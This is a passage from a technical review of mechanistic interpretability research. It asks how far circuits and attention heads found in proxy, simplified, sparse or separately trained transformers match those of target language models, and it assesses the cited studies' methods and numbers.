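Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the hidden vectors, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ measure how far those vectors are from a linear relation with each model's output. The terms $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much implementations of the same interpretation can vary. If the implementations vary widely, the bound is large even when the hidden vectors match perfectly.

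The algorithm also depends on the first step, finding components that don't matter. This is easier than finding a complete circuit because researchers can test components one at a time. But redundancy can mislead them, as it would have with the Delta Slot-Stack model's matrices. Researchers who altered several seemingly irrelevant components together could change the mechanism without noticing. They should check that each variant still behaves like the original on a wider set of inputs, including inputs that weren't used to select the components.

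### A direct test of a separated architecture

These methods could be combined to test whether a separated architecture, such as late fusion, can stand in for a standard transformer.

Researchers would train each architecture from five random seeds, using the same data, tokeniser and optimiser. That gives 10 pairs of standard models, 10 pairs of separated models and 25 mixed pairs. Because the pairs share models, researchers should resample whole models, not pairs, when estimating uncertainty. Separation can raise the loss, and a difference in skill could then be mistaken for a difference in mechanism. It would therefore help to include an earlier checkpoint of each standard model with the same loss as the separated models.

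The researchers would choose the behaviours to compare in advance and include one that the two architectures should handle differently, such as factual recall, since a late-fusion model can't move a looked-up fact between positions. The training data could include invented facts, such as which imaginary city an imaginary person lives in. A measure that shows a close match on recalling these facts is too lenient.

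**Similarity.** For each measure, the researchers would match components on one set of texts and score them on another. They could then place the result on a scale from chance to the seed baseline:

$$\text{relative fidelity}=\frac{s_{\text{mixed}}-s_{\text{chance}}}{s_{\text{seed}}-s_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $s_{\text{seed}}$ is the average over pairs of standard models. If unrelated heads score 0.50, standard seeds 0.80 and mixed pairs 0.74, the relative fidelity is 0.8. If the seed baseline is barely above chance, the measure is useless for this purpose.

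**Interventions.** The researchers would work out a circuit in the separated model and use it to predict the effects of interventions on the standard models, including the size of each effect. They would write down these predictions before intervening, then compare their accuracy with two baselines. The seed baseline for mechanisms would test how well a circuit found in one standard seed predicts the effects in another. The other baseline would use a simple rule, such as "the head that attends most to the previous token matters most", to show how much anyone could predict without the proxy.

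**Unfamiliar inputs.** The last part would repeat the tests on longer texts, random sequences of tokens and other inputs unlike the training data. The most useful inputs are those where the proxy's circuit would produce a specific mistake and a rival mechanism would produce a different answer, such as the lists of numbers that distinguish sorting from duplicate-checking. Standard models trained from different seeds may disagree on such inputs, in which case the proxy can predict only the mistakes they share.

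## How far separately trained models share attention heads and circuits

Even two models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, differ more internally than their similar outputs suggest. The similarity between such models, which is the baseline for judging a proxy, can therefore be low. The table orders the evidence by how much the models differ, starting with two analyses of a single model.

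| Comparison | Level of agreement | Evidence for shared mechanisms | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, two analyses | Circuits | Much the same components recur across prompts | They also recur across unrelated tasks, and two search methods find different circuits |
| Different seeds | Attention patterns | Many heads have close matches, and previous-token heads form at the same stage of training | Heads in middle layers match less well, and previous-token heads form in different layers |
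| Different seeds | Causal mechanism | A few heads carry the answer in every run | Their number ranges from one to about five |
| Different sizes, one family | Attention patterns, with some interventions | A large model can use a small model's patterns in many of its layers | Heads that attend alike on some sentences follow different rules on others |
| Different families | Circuits | GPT-2 and Pythia have heads with similar roles | They use different components to compare numbers |
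| Different attention designs | Circuits and algorithms | Two networks that add numbers share a general method | They carry out its steps differently |

### One model, several circuits

A comparison of two models' circuits means little if each circuit varies from prompt to prompt or looks the same for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for both problems in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that ranged from addition to school science questions. For each prompt, they estimated how much every attention head and feed-forward layer contributed to the answer. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10 per cent on at least half of 1,000 prompts.

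The circuits were consistent across prompts. For the median model and task, the task's circuit covered 88.6 per cent of the components selected for a single prompt. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward layers, which probably do work that almost any task needs.

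Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons did, but the task's circuit covered only 3.9 per cent of the neurons selected for a typical prompt.

Li and Subramani also repeated the search with a second method of estimating contributions. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. Under the first method, circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

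A proxy's circuit could therefore overlap with its target's just because both include the layers that every task uses. Researchers can check for this by comparing the proxy's circuit for one task with the target's circuit for an unrelated one. If that overlap is as high, the original match is not evidence that the models share a circuit specific to the task.

### Attention patterns across seeds

Bali and colleagues matched attention heads by taking the best cosine within a layer, and applied this method to 1,210 small language models. They trained 50 seeds of each of 24 designs with two, four or eight layers, and five seeds of each of two versions of GPT-2 small. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layer was near the middle in the eight- and twelve-layer models, and the gap between the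 most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

Heads in the first and last layers were also the most similar to other heads in their own layer. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, any of them will have a close match in a model trained from another seed, so some of this stability may be due to redundancy. Heads in the middle layers were the most distinctive, which makes them more interesting to study but harder to match. A comparison with shuffled patterns would help show how much of the stability comes from redundancy.

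The choice of optimiser also affected the scores. The researchers trained each design with Adam and with AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights at each step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and in all the attention-only models, while perplexity hardly changed. This may be because AdamW limits the growth of the query weights, as layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. In the two versions of GPT-2 small, the correlation between weight size and stability was −0.51 and −0.82. The paper also lists correlations of ±1 for two-layer models, but these are uninformative because any two points lie on a line. A proxy trained with AdamW and a target trained with Adam could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to separate streams.

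In later layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more when ablated, which is a reason not to ignore them, although the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream looked more stable than the heads, which is encouraging for comparisons of representations. However, the researchers scored the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

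*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five properties of a mechanism that might carry over to another model: its function, its position in the network, when it develops, how it interacts with other components, and where it lies in weight space. Trott tested two of these, position and development, for heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

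In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves of this attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The shared timing is informative, but the high correlations are unsurprising because all the curves start low and rise once. Larger models developed these previous-token heads slightly earlier and attended to the previous token more strongly. The heads' positions varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, they tended to form in the third layer in some seeds and in the fourth in others.

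These results support searching the target for a proxy's previous-token head, but not limiting the search to the same depth. They cover only attention, since Trott did not test what the heads contribute to predictions. In the evidence on separated models, Kerce and Fox's counts of position-dependent heads are also hard to interpret without knowing how much they vary between seeds.

### One head or five

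The strongest evidence about the effect of random seeds comes from interventions. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied the "John and Mary" task in ten runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in their seed. They used interchange interventions at the last token to look for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when copied from one prompt into another, transferred the answer on more than 90 per cent of prompts.

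All ten runs were 91 to 99 per cent accurate at the task, but the smallest sufficient set of heads contained one head in two runs, two in four runs and three in three runs. In the remaining run, no pair was enough, and the smallest set found had five heads. The researchers tested each head individually and all 10,296 pairs of heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, so only the count of five might fall with a better search.

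The 90 per cent threshold exaggerates some of these differences, because it counts a head that works on 91 per cent of prompts as sufficient but not one that works on 89 per cent. But some runs differ widely even without the threshold. The best single head worked on 99.4 per cent of prompts in one run and 23.6 per cent in another.

The runs may still share an algorithm. One model might have a single strong head that copies the right name to the output, while another uses three weaker heads to do the same. Researchers could learn from a proxy with one such head what kind of head to look for in the target, but not how many to ablate.

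The same researchers compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that share a training recipe. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the five needed two. This agreement among the five suggests that the training recipe or data may sometimes matter more than the seed.

Circuits also changed while a single model trained. In one Pythia run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent from step 20,000 to the end. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent. Comparing a proxy with an earlier checkpoint of the target with the same loss could therefore remove a difference in skill but introduce one in circuits. Researchers would need to compare several checkpoints to see how much the choice of checkpoint matters.

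Researchers would also need many prompts to tell whether a circuit needs a particular head. He and colleagues collected 855 false claims that a circuit could do without one of its heads. A researcher who relied only on the result from a sample of 100 prompts would have accepted such a claim 12 per cent of the time, and 38 per cent of the time when it was false by no more than two percentage points.

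### Small and large models of one family

Zhao, Li and Zhao (2025), in *IAM*, report that attention patterns match very closely between models of different sizes. For each attention head in Qwen2-72B, they found the head in Qwen2-7B with the most similar attention pattern on Wikipedia text. These pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.954.

Picking the best of several hundred candidates inflates this score, and attention sinks may inflate it further. The matches were also far from one to one. When the candidates came from the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B, one of its heads was the most frequent match for more than 1,200 of the large model's 5,120 heads. Many of these heads probably have only a simple pattern in common.

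To make large models more efficient, Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the attention patterns in the second half of Qwen2-72B's layers with the best matches from Qwen2-7B, while keeping the large model's own value paths. Perplexity rose moderately, from 8.5 to 11.2. When they chose the matches by correlation instead of cosine similarity, it rose to about 216. The later layers therefore depend on which tokens they attend to, and the small model's patterns were a fair substitute. This result is better evidence of a useful match than the average of 0.954.

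Replacing the patterns in early layers hurt the large model more than replacing those in a later block. On a broad multiple-choice exam, it answered 54 to 57 per cent of questions correctly with the patterns replaced in either of the first two blocks of eight layers, compared with 83 per cent when they were replaced in the ninth block. The layers whose patterns matched best were not the safest to replace. Zhao and colleagues suspect that small errors in early layers accumulate through later layers.

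Models of different sizes can also differ in how general their heads are. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help Pythia models interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, two heads in the third layer attended strongly from "lamb" to the adjective. When the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", one of them still attended to "friendly", but the other attended mainly to "of" because it was following position, attending to the word immediately before "lamb".

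The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that kept attending to the informative word, both when its distance changed and when it was a noun or verb instead of an adjective. But disabling such heads did little harm. The harm was about 30 times greater in the small model, partly because it has only 24 heads, compared with 384 in the larger one. Someone using the small model as a proxy would find real word-sense heads, but would underestimate how general they can be and greatly overestimate the damage from removing them.

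Models of different sizes seem to acquire abilities in a similar order. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) traced the circuits for four tasks through the training of Pythia models and found that each ability tends to develop after about the same number of tokens, whatever the model's size. Final circuits can still differ within a family. For example, He and colleagues found that exactly two heads suffice to recall a country's capital in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and exactly three in the models from the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion, though all three models were right at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

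### GPT-2 and Pythia

When Zhao and colleagues matched Qwen2-72B with Llama 3.2-1B, a model from a different family, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.954 to 0.568. The two families split text into different tokens, so the tokens had to be aligned before the comparison. The Llama model was also much smaller than Qwen2-7B. Some of the drop may therefore come from the alignment and the difference in size.

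Models can be compared by their circuits without using the same tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small to 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" appears twice. *S-inhibition heads* use this to steer later heads away from "John", and *name movers* then copy the remaining name to the output. When researchers ablate the name movers, backup heads do some of the copying instead.

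Tigges and colleagues checked whether Pythia models use a similar circuit. According to the summary of their results in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Pythia-160M has S-inhibition heads and four name movers. Like GPT-2 small, it also has heads that work against the correct name. This is good evidence that the heads play similar roles, but weaker evidence that they use the same mechanism, because two name movers can find the name by different cues. Sun and Toneva's Congruity test separated the two families on this task. The published list of heads also describes only one training run, and He and colleagues' ten runs show how much another run could differ.

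On other tasks the two models look less alike. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), comparing numbers depends on two attention heads in GPT-2 small, and on five heads and a feed-forward contribution in Pythia-160M. A researcher who used the GPT-2 result as a guide to Pythia would look for too few heads and miss the feed-forward contribution. Another search method might find a smaller or larger difference, since Li and Subramani's two methods agreed so little on a single model.

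Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, compared GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M without choosing a task. For each pair of heads in different layers, they calculated from the weights how strongly the earlier head could affect the later one, and measured how closely the sizes of the two heads' outputs varied together on ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, these two measures correlated most in the middle and late layers (0.20 in each). In Pythia-160M, the correlation was 0.40 in the early layers and −0.07 in the late ones. So the depth at which strongly connected heads tend to be active together differs between the two models.

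The GPT-2 and Pythia models both have 12 layers of 12 heads, and the researchers attribute the difference between them mainly to training. But the models also encode position differently, which could affect how their heads connect. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, while Pythia rotates queries and keys. With only one model from each family, the comparison also lacks a baseline for how much models differ when only the random seed changes. The result is evidence against assuming that models with the same layout are organised alike, but it is based on correlations, which don't establish how either model works.

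### Heads that share keys and values

In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use *grouped-query attention*, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, starting with the most important, to do 80 per cent of the possible damage.

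| Model | "John and Mary" task | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in fewer heads, which would make many large models easier to interpret than people expect. But a "head" is a different unit in the Qwen and Pythia models. Zeroing one set of shared values disables six query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the 7B model. If each removal in the table works this way, as the paper's description suggests, six removals could disable up to 36 query heads in the 1.5B model and 42 in the 7B, more than the 22 and 28 for the Pythia models of similar size.

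Another doubt is that the most important heads in the two larger Qwen models were in the first layer for both the name task and factual recall. All later layers depend on the first, so removing a large part of it might damage almost any task. Venkatesh compared this with removing randomly chosen heads in middle layers, which did no harm, but it would be fairer to test whether removing the same first-layer heads also ruins unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani's results give good reason to expect that it would.

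The table lists one removal for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the paper's text gives eight. Pythia-160M showed no ability on this induction test, although He and colleagues found sets of heads in the same model that carry the answer to an induction task. The 93 removals listed for Pythia-6.9B come from a test on 84 facts that all three Pythia models know. On the full set of 357 facts that Pythia-6.9B knows, four removals were enough.

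Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe, and that isolating the effect would take matched models with and without grouped-query attention. Li, Han and colleagues provide independent evidence that sharing keys and values makes heads more alike. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average strength of the correlation between two heads' activity was 0.360 for heads in the same group and 0.176 for heads in the same layer but different groups. An architectural choice can therefore affect which heads work together, even without separate streams, and can change what a researcher removes when ablating "one head".

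### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers can compare the methods two networks use in much more detail on small algorithmic tasks. One such task is *modular addition*, in which a network adds two numbers and wraps around, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Trained networks often represent each number $a$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ is a whole-number multiple of $2\pi/n$ and $n$ is the number at which counting wraps around. They use several such circles with different values of $w$.

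Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways to add numbers in this form. The *Clock* algorithm multiplies coordinates to add the angles:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb.$$

The *Pizza* algorithm avoids this multiplication by averaging the two points, which gives

$$\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

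The feed-forward layer then doubles the angle. For 3 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, the average of the two points lies in the direction of 4, and doubling gives 8. For 1 + 7, the points are opposite each other. Their average is the centre of the circle, which has no direction, so the network has to use its other circles.

Earlier researchers had found the Clock in a transformer with ordinary, learned attention. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza in small transformers with constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. A modest change in architecture thus seemed to lead to a different algorithm. The difference is visible in the logits. For one circle, the two algorithms give a possible answer $c$ the scores

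$$\text{Clock: } \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the Pizza's score also depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Two networks could therefore answer every sum correctly but with different confidence.

Later papers have made the contrast less sharp. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues established the angle-doubling step by listing the feed-forward layer's outputs for all inputs, which left open how the layer performs that step. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examines both kinds of transformer alongside two networks without attention, and describes the Clock and the Pizza as what the two designs are "claimed to learn".

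*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from several of its remainders. Among the numbers 0 to 11, for example, only 8 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 0 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons favours a set of evenly spaced answers, and several groups with different spacings together identify the right one. In a Pizza network adding numbers that wrap around at 59, one group favoured numbers about four apart. The paper finds this pattern in a network of each type, despite what it calls their "low level differences".

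A researcher who used the constant-attention network as a proxy for the one with learned attention would correctly infer that the target places numbers on circles and combines several circles to find the answer. They would also infer, wrongly, that the target is less confident when the two numbers are far apart on a circle.

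## Proxies made by simplifying or retraining an existing model

Researchers can make a proxy from the target model itself, by simplifying some of its parts or training it further under a constraint that makes it easier to interpret. This avoids some of the differences between separately trained models, and researchers can compare proxy and target part by part without first working out which heads correspond. But the simplification or extra training may change how the model produces a behaviour, even if its loss stays almost the same.

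### Fewer dimensions for keys and queries

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified single attention heads and tested whether the models still behaved like the originals. Their main example was a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position. The head in the second layer then attends to the most recent opening bracket at the same depth, which is the next one to close. In "( [ ]", the depth after the third bracket is 1, so the head attends to "(", which also has depth 1.

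The researchers simplified the second head in two ways. In one, they collected its keys and queries on 1,000 training strings, used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation, and kept only the first few of the 32 dimensions. In the other, they sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.

With only four dimensions, the proxy matched the original's predictions nearly 100 per cent of the time on strings whose sequence of opening and closing brackets also occurred in training. On new sequences, the original was almost always right, but the proxy disagreed with it considerably more often. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was about 75 per cent accurate. A proxy with eight dimensions did worse, partly because it failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often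 succeeded.

The familiar strings were also easier, because none was longer than 30 brackets and the training set contained much longer ones. When the researchers drew fresh strings from the training distribution, nearly all had new sequences, and the results nearly matched those on long strings with new sequences. So the proxy could fail even on the kind of input it was fitted to, and a test on short strings would not have revealed this.

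### Why the proxies understated generalisation

Discarded directions can affect which key a head attends to even if they account for little of the variation. Suppose the first coordinate of a key or query is 3 at even depths and −3 at odd ones, and the second is 1 at depth 2 and −1 at depth 4. A query at depth 2 is then (3, 1). Its score is 10 with a key at depth 2 and 8 with a key at depth 4, so the head correctly gives more attention to the key at depth 2. The first coordinate accounts for 90 per cent of the variation between these vectors. If a researcher keeps only that coordinate, both scores become 9 and the head no longer distinguishes the two depths. It still attends to the right key on strings with only one candidate at an even depth.

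Friedman and colleagues found errors of this kind. The simplified head often attended to a bracket whose depth differed from the correct depth by an even number. The keys and queries prominently encoded whether a depth was odd or even, and their simplified versions captured this better than the exact depth.

The choice of data adds to the problem because the directions came from training strings, where a direction that matters only at depth 11 or 12 would hardly show up. Fitting the proxy to deeper strings might help, but it would not preserve a direction that is important yet small at every depth.

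A simplification that doesn't depend on data had the opposite effect. The researchers gave all the second head's attention to its highest-scoring position. This proxy matched the original closely except on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On those strings, the original sometimes gave the most attention to the right bracket but too much to others, and the simplification removed this extra attention. A researcher using this proxy would therefore overestimate the original's accuracy on deeply nested strings.

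The same test on computer code gave smaller but consistent gaps. The models had four layers with four heads each and predicted the next character in Java functions. Simplified heads agreed with the originals more on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. For names that had appeared earlier in the function, reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on one of the other languages. That head behaved like an induction head, so someone studying only the simplified version would underestimate how well the copying mechanism carries over to new languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which a model can often predict from nearby text, and there was no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting. The researchers simplified only one head at a time in these tests, and simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger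 errors.

### Later tests of simplified models

A circuit is also a simplified proxy, since researchers test it by running the model with everything else ablated. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports how well GPT-2 circuits for the "John and Mary" task carry over to other versions of that task. With one search method and 5 per cent of the connections, a circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences (a full match is normally 1), −0.41 on a version with filler and −0.62 on one with three people. The drop fits the earlier results, but a score of 0.07 means the circuit hardly explained the original task either. A circuit found on the filler version scored higher on the ordinary sentences (0.33) than on its own version (0.18).

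Faithfulness scores can also favour the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size and checks whether the higher-scoring one also behaves better on new inputs. On a task about choosing a later year, the score ranked pairs of alternative circuits wrongly 4.4 per cent of the time when ablated components received values from other inputs, and 53.4 per cent of the time when they received zeros. But on the "John and Mary" task, zeros led to fewer errors than averages. The score ranked a reference circuit and an alternative wrongly 3.9 per cent of the time with zeros and 33.9 per cent with averages.

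*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests proxies for parts of GPT-2 on the worst inputs instead of typical ones. The proxies are sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a residual-stream vector from a few active units, and transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward layer. A formal verifier gives an upper bound on the largest gap between each proxy and the original, and a search for adversarial inputs gives a lower bound. Both bounds rose in later layers, so the growth is not just due to the verifier overestimating the gap. Transcoders generally had larger gaps than autoencoders, which have the easier task of reproducing their own input. Some of the growth may come from the residual stream itself, whose values tend to get larger with depth.

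A replacement can reproduce the target's behaviour exactly and still show the wrong number of steps. Ameisen and colleagues built their replacement model from cross-layer transcoders, which read the residual stream at one layer and write to several later ones. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, these transcoders can turn a circuit with several steps into a sum of one-step circuits. If the target combines A with B and then combines the result with C, the transcoder might compute the answer from all three in one step. The evidence comes from a toy model of logical operations whose true circuit was known, so it shows that the error can happen but not how common it is in language models.

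### Training attention to be sparse

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, train an existing model further so that its heads read from far fewer positions. They add a gate to every attention weight. The gate between positions $i$ and $j$ is open with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the head's output becomes

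$$\sum_{j\le i} g_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j, \qquad g_{ij}\in\{0,1\}.$$

Closing a gate does not rescale the remaining weights. In the toy example "the cat sat", the head had weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 on values of 1, 1 and 2, which gave an output of 1.24. If only the gate on "cat" is open, the output is 0.67. If all three gates are closed, the head outputs zero, which an ordinary softmax does not allow.

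Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss near a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the limit and falls when the loss is above it. The researchers set the limit at 3.50 for GPT-2 small, whose original loss was 3.48, and at 2.29 for OLMo-7B, whose original loss was 2.25. The final losses were within 0.01 of these limits, so perplexity rose by about 2 per cent for GPT-2 small and 4 per cent for OLMo-7B.

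The simplified GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its attention connections, and the simplified OLMo kept 0.44 per cent. On a text of 64 tokens, GPT-2 has fewer than ten connections left per head. The simplified OLMo scored close to the original model on a range of benchmarks.

The sparse models also had smaller circuits. The researchers needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 to account for 90 per cent of its preference for the right letter in a copying task, and 9 in the sparse version. Across tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. In a prompt about the opposite of "large", more than 40 heads in the original carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with 5 in the sparse model.

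### The original mechanism or a new one?

Draye and colleagues introduce the idea with two small models, one sparse and one ordinary, that both add two-digit numbers correctly. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer first attends to the two digits being added. In the next layer, it attends to the position that determines the carry, but only if there is one. In the ordinary model, attention is spread over so many positions that no such steps are visible.

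The example shows that a correct sum and a readable attention pattern in one model reveal little about the attention pattern in the other. Because the researchers trained the two adders separately, it doesn't show what happens when someone makes an existing model sparse. It also doesn't show that the ordinary adder uses a different algorithm. That adder may also add digits and carry, with value paths that cancel out much of what its heads read. Testing this would require intervening on its carries.

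GPT-2 provides more direct evidence. For the "John and Mary" task and the task about years, the most important heads in the sparse and original versions overlapped by about 40 to 50 per cent. How far this exceeds chance depends on how many heads were on each list, because two unrelated rankings of GPT-2's 144 heads would share 7 per cent of their top 10 on average, and 42 per cent of their top 60. For individual connections, the overlap was 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. The sparse model therefore kept some, but not much, of the original's attention pattern.

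Draye and colleagues write that they don't aim to preserve the original circuit and that they expect training to reorganise the computation. They also take their results as a sign that much of the original's attention is redundant. If the extra connections were redundant, one could remove them without retraining, but they report that imposing a hard limit on the number of connections after training breaks a model's performance. This suggests that the original uses many of its weak connections and that the sparse model has learned to work without them, though it isn't conclusive, because a fixed limit per position may cut the wrong connections.

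The gates may also remove GPT-2's attention sinks. In the sparse model, attention to the first token falls sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth layer on, but it stays high in the original. A researcher who used the sparse model to study attention sinks would wrongly conclude that GPT-2 has almost none in its later layers.

A useful control would be to train GPT-2 for just as long on the same data without the penalty. He and colleagues found that a model's circuits can change during ordinary training, so some of the reorganisation might have happened anyway.

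### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers restrict the weights instead of the attention pattern. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss.

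The circuit that closes a quoted string has only nine connections. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer detects opening quotation marks, whether single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type. An attention head's key and value are rarely this easy to interpret in a dense model.

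Sparse and dense models also tend to have high losses on the same tokens. The correlation between their losses on individual tokens was 0.93, close to the 0.94 between two dense models trained from different seeds. This measures similarity only in the models' outputs. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models for the same ability, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the best dense models.

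Two follow-ups from 2026 test how readable these models are. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that an automated method could explain up to 20 to 30 per cent of the nonzero weights that most affect the loss, compared with 0 to 3 per cent in dense models. This supports the claim that sparse weights are easier to interpret individually.

The second, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), is less encouraging about the circuits. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95 per cent accurate, with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible task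 of choosing "he" or "she". The search can therefore assemble a circuit for a task the model was never trained to do.

Circuits for sensible tasks also sometimes worked differently from the full model. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended evenly to every token and picked out the name through its values, which responded to little else. Another task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. All the examples used in the search had one male and one female name, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name worked just as well. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, but many of the 77 searches that reached the target loss produced circuits that nearly always failed.

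One possible cause is the final layer normalisation. Ablating most of a model makes its residual stream smaller, and the normalisation then magnifies whatever is left, so a few weak contributions can determine the model's answer. When Drori held the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger, but they generalised better in one model and worse in another.

Drori replaced ablated values with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful but larger circuits. The results also concern the search for circuits and leave open whether sparse training is a good idea. Barez and colleagues treat ablation tests as confirmation that the circuits in sparse models are necessary and sufficient. But Drori's examples show that sufficiency is a weak guide to mechanism, because a circuit can do the task by a method that the full model doesn't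 use.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues train bridges between a sparse model and an existing dense one, placing a bridge before each attention layer and each feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which turns the dense model's vector $h_i^d$ into a sparse one, and a decoder $g_i$, which turns the sparse model's vector $h_i^s$ back into a dense one.

Besides the usual prediction loss, training has three aims. The first is accurate translation, measured by

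$$\sum_i \Big[\mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\,h_i^s\big)+\mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\,h_i^d\big)\Big],$$

where NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the vector being predicted. The second is that the sparse model can take over from the dense one at any bridge and still produce the dense model's output probabilities. The third is the same in the other direction. The bridges therefore train the two models to be interchangeable at every layer, in a way that resembles model stitching.

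These mixed runs switch between the models only once. A four-layer model has eight attention and feed-forward sublayers, so there are 256 ways to choose which model supplies each one. The researchers would ideally train on all of them, and regard runs with one switch as a first approximation. A sparse sublayer could fit well at the end of a series of sparse sublayers and still fail between two dense ones.

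To transfer an intervention from the sparse model to the dense one, the researchers pick one channel in the sparse model and calculate how much its value would change if the prompt were different. Suppose the value is 2 when a string opens with a double quotation mark and −2 when it opens with a single one, so switching from double to single changes it by −4. If the bridge translates one unit of that channel into (0.5, 0, −1) in the dense model, they multiply this vector by −4 and add the result, (−2, 0, 4), to the dense model's stream. They can also add only a fraction of this change.

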